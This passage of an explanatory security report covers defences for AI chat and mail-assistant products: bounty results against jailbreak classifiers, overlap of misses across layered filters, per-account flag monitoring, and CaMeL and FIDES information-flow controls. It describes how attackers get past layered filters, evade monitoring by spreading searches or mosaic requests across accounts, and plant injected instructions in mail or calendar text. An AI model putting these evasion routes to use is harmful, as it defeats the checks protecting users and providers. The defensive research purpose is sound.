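The previous generation had 13 vulnerabilities and the exchange classifier had two, but these counts are too small to be decisive. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in 20. But this calculation treats queries as independent, which they aren't when one person sends thousands of them. The researchers also changed the bounty scheme, four of the eight questions and the model behind the classifiers along the way.

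Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find and got answers to at least six. Under the threat statement for the chat service, a method is a breach if it gets correct answers to at least half the questions, so by the service's own definition the classifiers failed once. The attacker in that statement has three months but is less skilled than a professional red-teamer, so he might not find the attack himself.

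The version with two stages and no probe also survived its bounty programme without an attack that answered all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and automated tools. This matters a great deal for interpreting the bounty results, because bounty hunters had sent several hundred thousand queries without finding attacks that a few experts could find. There is no obvious reason why the final system should be different, and in February 2026 AISI published its automated attack on deployed classifiers. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's tests also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

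During development, bugs in the software around the classifiers sometimes worked as jailbreaks, because a classifier can't block text that never reaches it. A developer should test the whole path from the user's prompt to the model's answer.

Still, this is probably the strongest published evidence for any classifier against jailbreaks. Attackers with money at stake had many hours to adapt, and a successful attack took them days of work. This result gives the chat service much better support than a static test would for a promise about how much work an attack takes.

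Other kinds of lightweight filter do much worse. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested five simple defences, including filtering the input and having a model review the answer, on ten small open models. The defences stopped straightforward attacks, but long prompts with many steps of reasoning consistently got past them.

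### Do classifiers work for broader harms?

Weapons of mass destruction are a relatively easy case for a classifier because few people have a good reason to ask for detailed production instructions, and the answers that would help an attacker are long and technical. Most other harms are harder to separate from ordinary work. A company testing its own network may ask how to exploit a weakness in the same words as a criminal, and a fraudulent e-mail may contain nothing that a real one wouldn't.

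Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to cybersecurity, where they have been much more intrusive. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it chose a wide safety margin and that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses. Two months later it released Fable 5.2, whose safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing. Anthropic says they are just as robust. They still block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A less capable Claude model answers the blocked requests.

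Researchers who need the full model can apply for access to Mythos, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same model as Fable, offered to approved organisations. So when the text doesn't show whether a request is legitimate, Anthropic checks who is asking. This makes sense for a research institute but is less useful for the students, nurses and worried parents who use the chat service. The service's developer shouldn't expect a 0.05% refusal rate from a classifier that covers much more than weapons.

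### Do they work for prompt injections?

A classifier that looks for forbidden subjects does little to protect the mail assistant, because forwarding an invoice isn't a forbidden subject. Classifiers that look for strange text don't solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, set to flag 1% of harmless messages. Their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time because it was written in normal English.

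The idea behind the exchange classifier is more promising, because a classifier that can see both the owner's request and what the assistant is about to do has a better chance of noticing that something is wrong. Shi and colleagues tried this too. One of their classifiers compared the user's request with the model's response and never saw the untrusted text, so an attacker couldn't influence it directly. Another compared the untrusted text with the response to check whether the model had followed instructions in it. Both had mediocre results, even against attacks that weren't designed to fool them.

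More context doesn't always help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem about refunds applies to the classifier as well as the assistant, because a payment based on a false approval still fits an owner's request to handle refunds. Comparing the request with the action works best when they clearly don't match, for example when the owner asks only for a summary and the assistant tries to send mail. But a few lines of ordinary code can also prevent that, by withholding the mail-sending tool when the request is only for a summary.

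## Combining safeguards and watching across requests

A trained model, a classifier and a rule in ordinary code each stop some attacks that the others let through, so developers usually combine them, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. The added protection depends mainly on whether the layers miss the same attacks.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two filters check every prompt, either one can block it, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the second filter catches 90% of the attacks that get past the first, so only 1% get past both. A third such filter would bring this down to 0.1%. But if the filters miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing, and 10% still get through.

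Most real pairs lie somewhere in between. A common measure of the overlap is the phi coefficient, φ, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. If the filters have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and a share $J$ of all attacks gets past both, then

$$\varphi = \frac{J - m_1 m_2}{\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}}.$$

φ is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the filters miss exactly the same attacks. (Filters with different miss rates can't reach 1, because the weaker one must miss something that the stronger one catches.) When both filters have the same miss rate $m$, the formula rearranges to

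$$J = m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m).$$

With $m$ = 10%, the combined miss rate is 3.7% when φ is 0.30 and about 7.8% when φ is 0.75. Multiplying the two miss rates would give 1%.

The formula assumes that either filter can block a prompt on its own. It doesn't fit Anthropic's two-stage classifier, because the second stage checks only what the first flags and so can't catch an attack that the first misses.

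False alarms also add up. Two filters that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless traffic will together flag between 1% and 2% of it, and the more their mistakes overlap, the closer the total is to 1%.

### Why layers miss the same attacks

Filters can fail together even if they have no weakness in common. For example, 800 of 1,000 attacks might be so crude that both filters always catch them, while the other 200 are hard and each filter misses a random half of them. Each filter then misses 100 attacks (10%), and both miss about 50 (5%). That is five times the 1% predicted by multiplying their miss rates, and the correlation between their misses, φ, is 0.44. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty alone can make independently written programs fail on the same inputs.

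The other possible cause is a shared weakness. For example, two filters built on similar language models might misclassify the same phrasing. Knowing the cause helps a developer choose a fix, because replacing one filter with a different kind removes a shared weakness but may do little about attacks that are hard for every filter to detect.

### Rules and language models as gates

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap for gates, which approve or block each action an agent proposes, such as deleting a database. One gate was a list of 174 rules, each of which checks the action's text for a pattern. The other four were general-purpose language models, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, instructed to judge the same text. Yang ran all five on 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that they should have blocked.

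For each pair of gates, the table shows how many of those 560 actions both missed. The last column, calculated from Yang's figures, shows how many both would have missed if their mistakes had been independent.

| Pair of gates | Both missed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku + Claude Opus | 29 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku + Claude Sonnet | 43 | 10 |
| Claude Opus + Claude Sonnet | 49 | 10 |
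| Rules + Claude Haiku | 9 | 8 |
| Rules + Claude Opus | 7 | 8 |
| Rules + Claude Sonnet | 10 | 13 |

Multiplication works well for a rule list combined with a language model but badly for two language models. φ was between −0.04 and 0.04 for every pairing of the rules with a model, and between 0.15 and 0.60 for every pair of models. Using models from different companies didn't help much. A DeepSeek model, which Yang tested on only part of the collection, had a φ of 0.27 to 0.44 with the other four models.

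These figures count an action as caught if the gate sent it to a human for review, which is fair only if a human reviews it. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to review. If those count as misses, its miss rate rises from 1.4% to 9.8%, and it drops from the most accurate model to an ordinary one.

Yang also converts each combination into an equivalent number of independent layers,

$$n = \frac{\ln J}{\ln g},$$

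where $g$ is the geometric mean of the gates' miss rates. Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions and together missed 5.2%, so $n = \ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105 \approx 1.3$. With reviews counted as misses, all four language models together were worth about 1.65 independent layers. The rules and a single model were worth between 1.9 and 2.1.

A gate's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it adds. Yang took each set of three language models and counted the missed actions that one more gate would catch, again treating reviews as misses. Over the four sets, the rules caught 86 and the fourth language model caught 22. An extra pack of rules for cloud services lowered the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught no more of the actions that the three models had missed.

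The case for rules is weaker than it looks in the table. Most of the actions came from two collections that Yang's project had also used to tune or repair the rules. On a third collection, which covers cloud services and similar systems, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions. Even if their mistakes were independent, they would have let through about half of what the safeguard paired with them missed. In a test on 598 risky shell scripts from another research team, the mistakes in pairs that included the rules were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Yang couldn't establish independence in a formal test on the main data either.

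None of the actions came from an adaptive attacker. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them and then try to manipulate the language model. The mail assistant's developer therefore can't treat the rules and the model as independent safeguards against the stranger in the threat statement.

Yang tried to find out why the language models failed together, but did not identify the cause. He grouped the actions by difficulty, measured by how many of the other gates missed them, and checked how much of the overlap remained within each group. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess overlap, depending on which gates he used to measure it and how he counted reviews. He also tested whether disguised commands tend to fool several models at once. They fooled pairs of models less often than plain commands did, though he had very few cases to compare.

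### Seven layers around one model

The φ values of 0.30 and 0.75 in the arithmetic above come from a study of jailbreaks, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put seven defences around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and attacked each defence separately with the same 100 forbidden requests. All fifteen pairs of defences they could measure were positively correlated. Most of the correlation disappeared when they compared requests of similar difficulty. Which pairs stayed correlated depended on how they graded the answers and set the filters.

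A revised version of the study includes a control that makes the result easier to interpret. The same attack was run several times against the undefended model to measure how well the successes in one run matched those in another. The average φ was 0.62. The fifteen pairs of defences, measured again, had a φ between 0.49 and 0.65. Two different defences therefore failed on the same requests about as consistently as repeated attacks on the undefended model succeeded on the same requests.

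The most likely reason is that some forbidden requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever defence is used. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the correlation on Vicuna but only 34% on Llama 2, which refuses far more readily. Alotaibi and colleagues had expected to find that the defences fail together because they all depend on the same underlying model. Their data can't confirm or rule this out, because testing it would require changing the model while keeping the defences the same.

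In either case, the developer of a layered system can't multiply the miss rates to estimate how many attacks will get past every layer. The range from 0.30 to 0.75 is a rough guide at best, since most of these defences let through more than half the attacks. With strong filters that each miss 10%, the missed attacks may overlap more or less than that range suggests.

### What extra layers bought and what they cost

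The revised study also tested attacks on the combined layers, which a real attacker would face. The first column of the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when a program searched for working prompts by recombining sentences. The second gives the share that succeeded when a language model rewrote the request instead. The language model had only about a thirtieth as many tries, so a lower figure in the second column doesn't mean the defence did better. The last column gives the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

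| Defence on Vicuna-7B | Search program succeeded | Rewriting model succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for odd tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe on an early part of the model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Probe on the middle of the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Added prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
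| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Separate guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | | 83% |

The guard model (a language model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe) provided almost all the protection against the search program. Adding the other six defences lowered the attack success rate from 3% to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%. The combined system refused 23 harmless requests that none of the seven defences had refused on its own. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, it refused 398.

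These are weak defences around an old model, and a developer could build a better combination. A developer might still want a second layer, because the guard model's failure rate rose from 3% to 19% when the attacker changed methods, even though the new attacker had far fewer tries. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt that carried a string of optimised tokens but none of the prompts written in fluent English. A developer gains most from adding a layer that stops a kind of attack the existing layers can't, and needs to test against several kinds of attack to find one.

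Results for single layers also failed to predict the strength of the combination, so the only dependable figure comes from attacking the complete system. On 47% of requests, the attack had succeeded against every one of the six weaker defences when each was tested alone. Against the six together, it succeeded on 57%. Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but chance may explain much of it. If two runs against the undefended model each succeed on 74% of requests with a φ of 0.62, the formula for $J$ gives only about 67% of requests on which both succeed. Requiring six separate runs to succeed lowers the figure further, even if the layers have no effect. In the first version of the study, the error went the other way, with a predicted success rate of 19% and no actual successes.

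### Keep the attacker from learning which layer refused

In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) defeated a pipeline of input and output filters on 71% of a set of dangerous requests by getting past its layers one after another. The same filters had stopped every earlier attack on that set, according to *STACK*, the technical paper on the work. They were also stricter than would be practical in a real product, with a false positive rate of 15%.

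The 71% figure applies to an attacker who knows which component blocked each request. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* notes that some commercial systems reveal this, although they could withhold it. An attacker with this information can work on getting past one component at a time. Without it, he can't tell whether a change to his prompt got it past the first filter, only for the second to block it, or achieved nothing.

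The chat service should therefore return the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request. Timing can also reveal the layer, since an immediate refusal probably came from the input filter, while an answer that breaks off halfway points to the output filter. The developer can hide this difference by holding back the answer until all the checks have finished. This also keeps the customer from seeing the harmless-looking start of an answer that the filter later stops, but it makes every customer wait longer. Identical refusals also leave a nurse with a legitimate question unsure whether to reword it or give up.

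A uniform refusal is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because an attacker can know exactly which layers exist and still learn less from each attempt. The developer can measure how much protection the uniform refusal adds by testing twice, once with testers who can see which layer refused and once with testers who see only what a customer would.

### From single requests to patterns

The filters described so far check one exchange at a time. As long as nobody counts the failures, an attacker can fail thousands of times and start afresh with each request. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated attack that defeated two deployed classifiers, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. But the attack set off many flags while it searched (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026).

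AISI and Davies and colleagues both conclude that developers need to supplement filters on single interactions with "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across traffic. Such a monitor must detect the search for an attack early enough to interrupt it, but it doesn't have to recognise the finished attack.

The simplest version counts flags per account. If the chat service's classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and a typical customer has 1,000 exchanges a month, that customer gets one false flag every two months on average. If false flags were spread evenly, an honest account would almost never get ten in one month, so ten flags from one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag.

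Reviewers can also learn from how similar an account's flagged texts are. Ten flags on different questions about infectious disease probably come from a student, while ten slightly reworded versions of one question suggest that somebody is testing the filter. If an account collects flags for a week and then suddenly stops getting them while still asking about the same subject, the attacker may have found a way past the filter, so a reviewer should read those unflagged conversations first.

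Batch monitoring searches for patterns shared across accounts, such as unusual passages that appear in many customers' requests, or groups of accounts that opened on the same day and paid with the same card. This may help the service recognise when one attacker is using many accounts.

The mail assistant's provider can compare messages across inboxes. In the earlier example, an attacker who sent one malicious e-mail to 100,000 owners got invoices from about 200 of them. If the provider notices after 1,000 copies and removes the rest, the attacker gets invoices from about two owners. If the attacker uses a language model to word every copy differently, the provider has to look for similar meanings or the same forwarding address instead of identical text.

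### How many accounts would an attacker need?

Suppose that finding an attack takes $N$ queries, that the classifier flags a share $q$ of them, and that the service closes an account after $k$ flags. The attacker then needs about

$$A = \frac{Nq}{k}$$

accounts. With 600,000 queries, half of them flagged, and a limit of ten flags, that is

$$A = \frac{600{,}000 \times 0.5}{10} = 30{,}000.$$

Each account costs $5, including a new phone number or payment card, so the attacker would spend $150,000 on accounts alone. His budget in the chat service's threat statement is $20,000, which buys 4,000 accounts. Without monitoring, he could use a single account and pay only for the queries.

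All these inputs are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If the classifier flags only 1% of the queries, the attacker needs 600 accounts, which cost $3,000. If the limit applies per month, he can stop at nine flags in each account and resume the next month. Each account can then collect 27 flags over his three months without being closed, so he needs only about 11,100 accounts. A limit on total flags would prevent this, but it would eventually close honest long-term customers' accounts too. The developer should measure $q$ in red-teaming by logging every flag that testers trigger on the way to a successful attack.

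Closing accounts automatically would also be hard on some customers, because false flags aren't spread evenly. If the classifier wrongly flags one biology question in 20, a student who asks 200 of them in a month reaches the limit. It would be better if the tenth flag triggered human review or temporarily stricter filters, and the service closed an account only if its conversations looked like an attack. Reviewers would still have far fewer accounts to read than if they checked every flag.

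### What monitoring misses

A monitor can only count the attempts that reach it. An attacker who develops a method on an open-weight model, or on another company's service, can then need only a few queries to the monitored system. Alotaibi and colleagues' results suggest that the success of this approach depends on the safeguard. Prompts they had developed against the undefended Vicuna succeeded on 76% of requests when the filter for improbable text was in place, because it rarely flagged fluent prompts, but on only 1% with the guard model. Those prompts had been developed on the same underlying model, whereas the attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed on different models seldom worked.

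An attacker with a borrowed method will therefore often have to adapt it to the product, which leaves some traces, though fewer than searching for a method from scratch. Once somebody publishes a method that works against that product, others can use it without leaving even those traces. The account calculation doesn't cover people who use an attack that someone else found.

Splitting a task across accounts is harder to detect than splitting a search. If an attacker requests each harmless part of a mosaic prompt from a different account, no account has a suspicious history, and the classifier may never flag anything. The provider would have to link the accounts and then judge what the parts accomplish together. Many honest customers request the same parts, so a monitor sensitive enough to link the attacker's accounts would also link those of many unrelated customers.

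Monitoring also reduces privacy. To compare conversations over weeks, the provider has to store them, and the chat service's customers include parents who ask about their children's illnesses. Stored conversations can leak, and staff can misuse them. The provider can reduce the risk by keeping only the time and type of each flag, and storing an account's text only after it has several flags. But then the reviewer can't read what an attacker wrote before storage began.

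Under some business contracts, the provider stores none of the customer's text. Filters can still check each exchange as it happens, and the provider can keep a running count of flags if the contract allows it. But the provider can't reread old conversations when it learns about a new attack. Someone else has to do that, most obviously the customer, which holds the records and knows its users.

Such a customer may also serve thousands of people through one account. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a company that sends a million harmless exchanges a month collects about 500 false flags, so a provider that closes accounts after ten flags would close this one on the first day. A higher limit would let one attacker hide among the company's users. If the company attaches a random but stable code to each user's requests, the provider can count flags per user without learning anyone's name. This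 works only if the company makes it hard for one person to get many codes.

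## Limiting what a deceived model can do

To support a containment claim, a developer assumes an attacker will fool the model, decides in advance which actions the model may take with which data, and enforces those decisions in ordinary code that no incoming text can change.

### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data. The agent can read private data, process text that a stranger may have written, and send information to the outside world. The mail assistant has all three. If the developer removes any one, the theft fails because the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to give the agent false instructions, or no way to get the data out.

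The outside channel is easy to overlook. An agent can leak stolen text through the address of an image it loads, a web page it opens or a link the user clicks. Removing the assistant's email-sending tool is therefore not enough if it shows web images in its summaries. Willison lists 17 reports of such leaks between 2023 and 2025, in products that include ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed most of them quickly, usually by closing the channel. But users can recreate the combination by connecting tools from several companies, and no single vendor can prevent that.

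Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's, because it also covers deleting files and making payments. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. Meta applies the rule to a mail assistant, which could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The last option suits our mail assistant best, because the owner wants summaries of strangers' mail and rarely needs to write to an unknown address without checking the draft first.

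An agent may also change its configuration during a session. For example, it can search the web and then lose its outside connection before it opens private files. The connection must stay off, because any malicious web page the agent read is still in its context. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against spam or false answers.

### Least privilege and default denial

Under the principle of least privilege, which is much older than language models, each program gets only the access it needs for its task. An agent should have only the access it needs for the current request, not for everything the product can do.

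Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested a simple defense called Tool Filter on the AgentDojo benchmark. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model selects the tools that the request needs, and the system switches off the rest. This reduced successful injections against a GPT-4o agent from 152 to 20. Some attacks will still succeed, because an agent that has to answer a message needs the same sending tool that the attacker wants to use.

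Permissions should therefore cover both which tool the agent calls and what goes into each call. They should also deny by default, meaning the code rejects any call that no rule allows. A list of forbidden calls would let through anything its author forgot to include. The mail assistant's rules might allow it to send mail only to the owner's contacts and attach only files the owner named.

A sandbox, which restricts a program's access to files and the network, is usually too coarse to contain a deceived model. *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a 2025 paper on business use, points out that a sandbox that allows outgoing e-mail also allows a plausible e-mail containing stolen data. To stop that e-mail, the code has to track where the recipient's address and the attachment came from.

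### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) keeps track of this. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose the owner tells the mail assistant, "Send September's invoice to the address in Maria's latest mail."

1. A privileged model reads the owner's request, but none of the mail, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
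2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs information from a message, the interpreter passes the message to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as an address. The privileged model never sees this value.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
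4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary Python checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call. According to TechSpot, the system can also ask the user to confirm.

The plan for this request might look like this:

```
mail    = latest_mail(sender="Maria")
address = ask_reader("Which address does she give?", mail)
invoice = find_file("invoice September")
send_mail(to=address, attachment=invoice)
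```

The friendly note from the introduction contains a request for last month's invoices, but the owner wants only a summary of today's mail. If the note fools an ordinary assistant, the assistant searches for the invoices and sends them.

With CaMeL, the privileged model has already written a plan to fetch today's mail, have the quarantined model summarise it and show the result. The note may fool the quarantined model, but it can at most corrupt the summary, because that model can't send anything and the plan has no step for sending.

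The request about Maria is harder because the plan does send an invoice. A stranger posing as Maria could supply his own address, and the quarantined model would correctly return it. The program would run exactly as planned, so separating the two models doesn't prevent this. But the labels show that the address comes from an outside message and that the stranger isn't among the people who may read the invoice, so a suitable policy blocks the call or refers it to the owner.

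Willison had proposed the two-model separation in 2023. CaMeL mainly added the labels and policies, which deal with attacks that change the data but not the plan.

### FIDES and the rules for labels

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) uses labels in a similar way but plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or to a quarantined model. It can also read the contents, but FIDES then treats everything the model does next as untrusted.

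Each label has two parts. The first records whether the data is trusted, and the second is the set $R$ of people who may read it. If a new value $z$ is computed from $x$ and $y$, then

$$z \text{ is trusted only if both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are}, \qquad R_z = R_x \cap R_y.$$

For example, if Anna, Ben and the owner may read one document, and Ben, Carla and the owner may read another, only Ben and the owner may read a summary of both. FIDES can then enforce two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and any inputs that matter, came from trusted data. The second allows data to leave only if every recipient is in $R$.

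The second policy limits the damage from an injection but doesn't prevent one. An attacker might still make the assistant send Ben a document, but only one that Ben was already allowed to read.

FIDES can also restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer, for example to yes or no when the planner's query is whether an e-mail contains a meeting request. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't fit new instructions into it. A developer may decide that this is safe enough for adding a calendar entry. It would be a poor way to approve a refund, because a single wrong "yes" would be enough for the attacker to get the money.

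### Simpler designs

Not every product needs such an elaborate system. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
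| Action selector | The model chooses from a few fixed actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, for example, yes or no | Get his own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only through named variables | Change the contents of the variables |
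| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Change values within the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt after using it to choose an action | Influence the choice of action, but not the wording of the final answer |

The map-reduce pattern would suit an assistant that has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. One model reads each file separately and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file sent to the accounts department, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

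### What the limits cost

These restrictions make agents less capable. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Costa and colleagues give detailed results for agents on GPT-4o. The first three rows of the table show the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack. The averages are simple means of the four columns.

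| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Labels and policies only | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |
| Tasks whose steps depend on data the agent finds | 5% | 10% | 44% | 43% | |

The last row explains much of the loss in banking and Slack. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent. The travel result was poor because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. When OpenAI's o1 replaced it, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Better planning models should therefore recover some of the loss, but not on tasks that the policy forbids.

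No attack in the AgentDojo benchmark got past FIDES's policies. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes, but Costa and colleagues rejected all three after reading them. Their reasons for rejecting such cases included that the policy allowed the action or that the attack only changed some text. The agent's output could therefore be wrong even though no attack broke the stated rules. Costa and colleagues used a standard attack from the benchmark without adapting it to FIDES, so the case for FIDES rests mainly on its design.

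The limits also require more computation. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted both systems to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planning model the full history again at every step. The gap would probably be smaller on short office tasks.

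### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the plan or bring a value into a tool call where the policy forbids it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* formally proves, for a simplified model of such agents, that an injection can't add a call. CaMeL's guarantee depends on the interpreter, labels and policies being correct and the owner's request being trustworthy. An owner who pastes text from a malicious website into the request lets the attacker influence the plan.

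Even when all of this holds, the content can be wrong. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an owner asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry can't change the recipient but can rewrite the whole message. For the mail assistant's owner, a false summary that hides an urgent warning could be as harmful as a leaked invoice.

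Policies can also be too loose. A rule that lets the assistant email any of the owner's contacts fails if the attacker is a contact or if the assistant can add new contacts. Whoever writes the rules has to anticipate these cases, because the system will enforce even a bad rule.

Labels can also miss an influence that doesn't involve copying data. For example, a plan might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if a private message mentions an illness. If the variable stays "no", it may have no private label, because that value was in the plan from the start. But anyone who sees it learns that the message doesn't mention an illness. Garby and colleagues found a gap of this kind in CaMeL, which doesn't label the value when the program skips the branch. One leak reveals very little, but a plan that runs many such tests could reveal much more. CaMeL's strict mode also labels values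 according to the decisions that led to them, which reduces these leaks but blocks more legitimate work. Costa and colleagues deliberately accept indirect leaks in FIDES, because preventing them would rule out most actions after the agent has read anything confidential.

The hardest cases are those where the next step must depend on untrusted text. If the owner says "do whatever my accountant asks in her latest mail", the system can't plan the right steps before reading the email. It has to refuse, ask the owner, or use the email only to select from a short list of harmless actions.

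### Closing some of the gaps

CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident-response team has approved. If the plan doesn't include the approval, CaMeL detects the problem only when it reaches the disconnection, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. Their extension, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a diagram of all its possible paths and checks them before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends a description of it to the planning model, which can repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

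Agents that use a screen are harder to restrict, because the same click could open a message or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues had the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything it thought might appear on the screen. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

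According to the abstract, the system keeps up to 57% of the performance of the best models, measured with five attempts per task. On 109 tasks chosen for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five. An ordinary user has no automatic check to pick out the successful attempt, so they would see results closer to the first-attempt figure.

The isolated planner prevented attackers from adding new actions, but not from influencing which branch the agent took. Misleading elements on a web page could cause the screen-reading model to report something false, and the agent would then follow the wrong part of its plan. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing several sources of information about the page, but their attacks still succeeded. They conclude that any defence against this for screen-using agents will be probabilistic and cannot guarantee protection.

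*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a 2026 paper on multi-agent systems, describes an injection that starts in a database and spreads from one agent to another. If the second agent treats a message from the first as a trusted request, text that was quarantined in the first agent can influence the second agent's plan. Agents therefore have to pass the labels along with the data.

### Human approval

Most products rely on a simpler safeguard, asking the user. According to Kolluri and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-using agent and GitHub Copilot all ask for confirmation before consequential actions. In Visual Studio Code, Copilot's chat agent can use read-only tools without asking, but it needs the user's approval for all others.

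Approval works only if the person pays attention. Suppose an owner gets 20 approval requests a day and one in 1,000 is an attack. He will see an attack about once every 50 days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless requests, and by then he may no longer read them. Security researchers call this confirmation fatigue or approval fatigue, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions.

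Labels can reduce requests for approval, because the system needs approval only for actions that the policy doesn't already allow. Kolluri and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini. Their agent, Prudentia, is a version of FIDES that is given the policies and tries to plan actions they allow. The figure for Prudentia's approvals is calculated from the reduction they report.

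| Agent | Approvals needed in all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and policies only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also ask the owner to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. If a harmless e-mail contains ten tasks, the owner confirms the e-mail once and the agent carries out all ten. This saves nine interruptions but makes a mistake much more harmful, because an owner who vouches for a malicious e-mail lets it direct the rest of the work. The study counts how often the agents ask, but it doesn't test how well people answer and assumes that they reject every malicious request.

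If the model writes the request's description of an action, an attacker who has fooled the model may be able to make a dangerous action look routine. The mail assistant should therefore use ordinary code to show the actual recipient, the attachment and the source of the address. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing the labels and origins of the data for the same reason.

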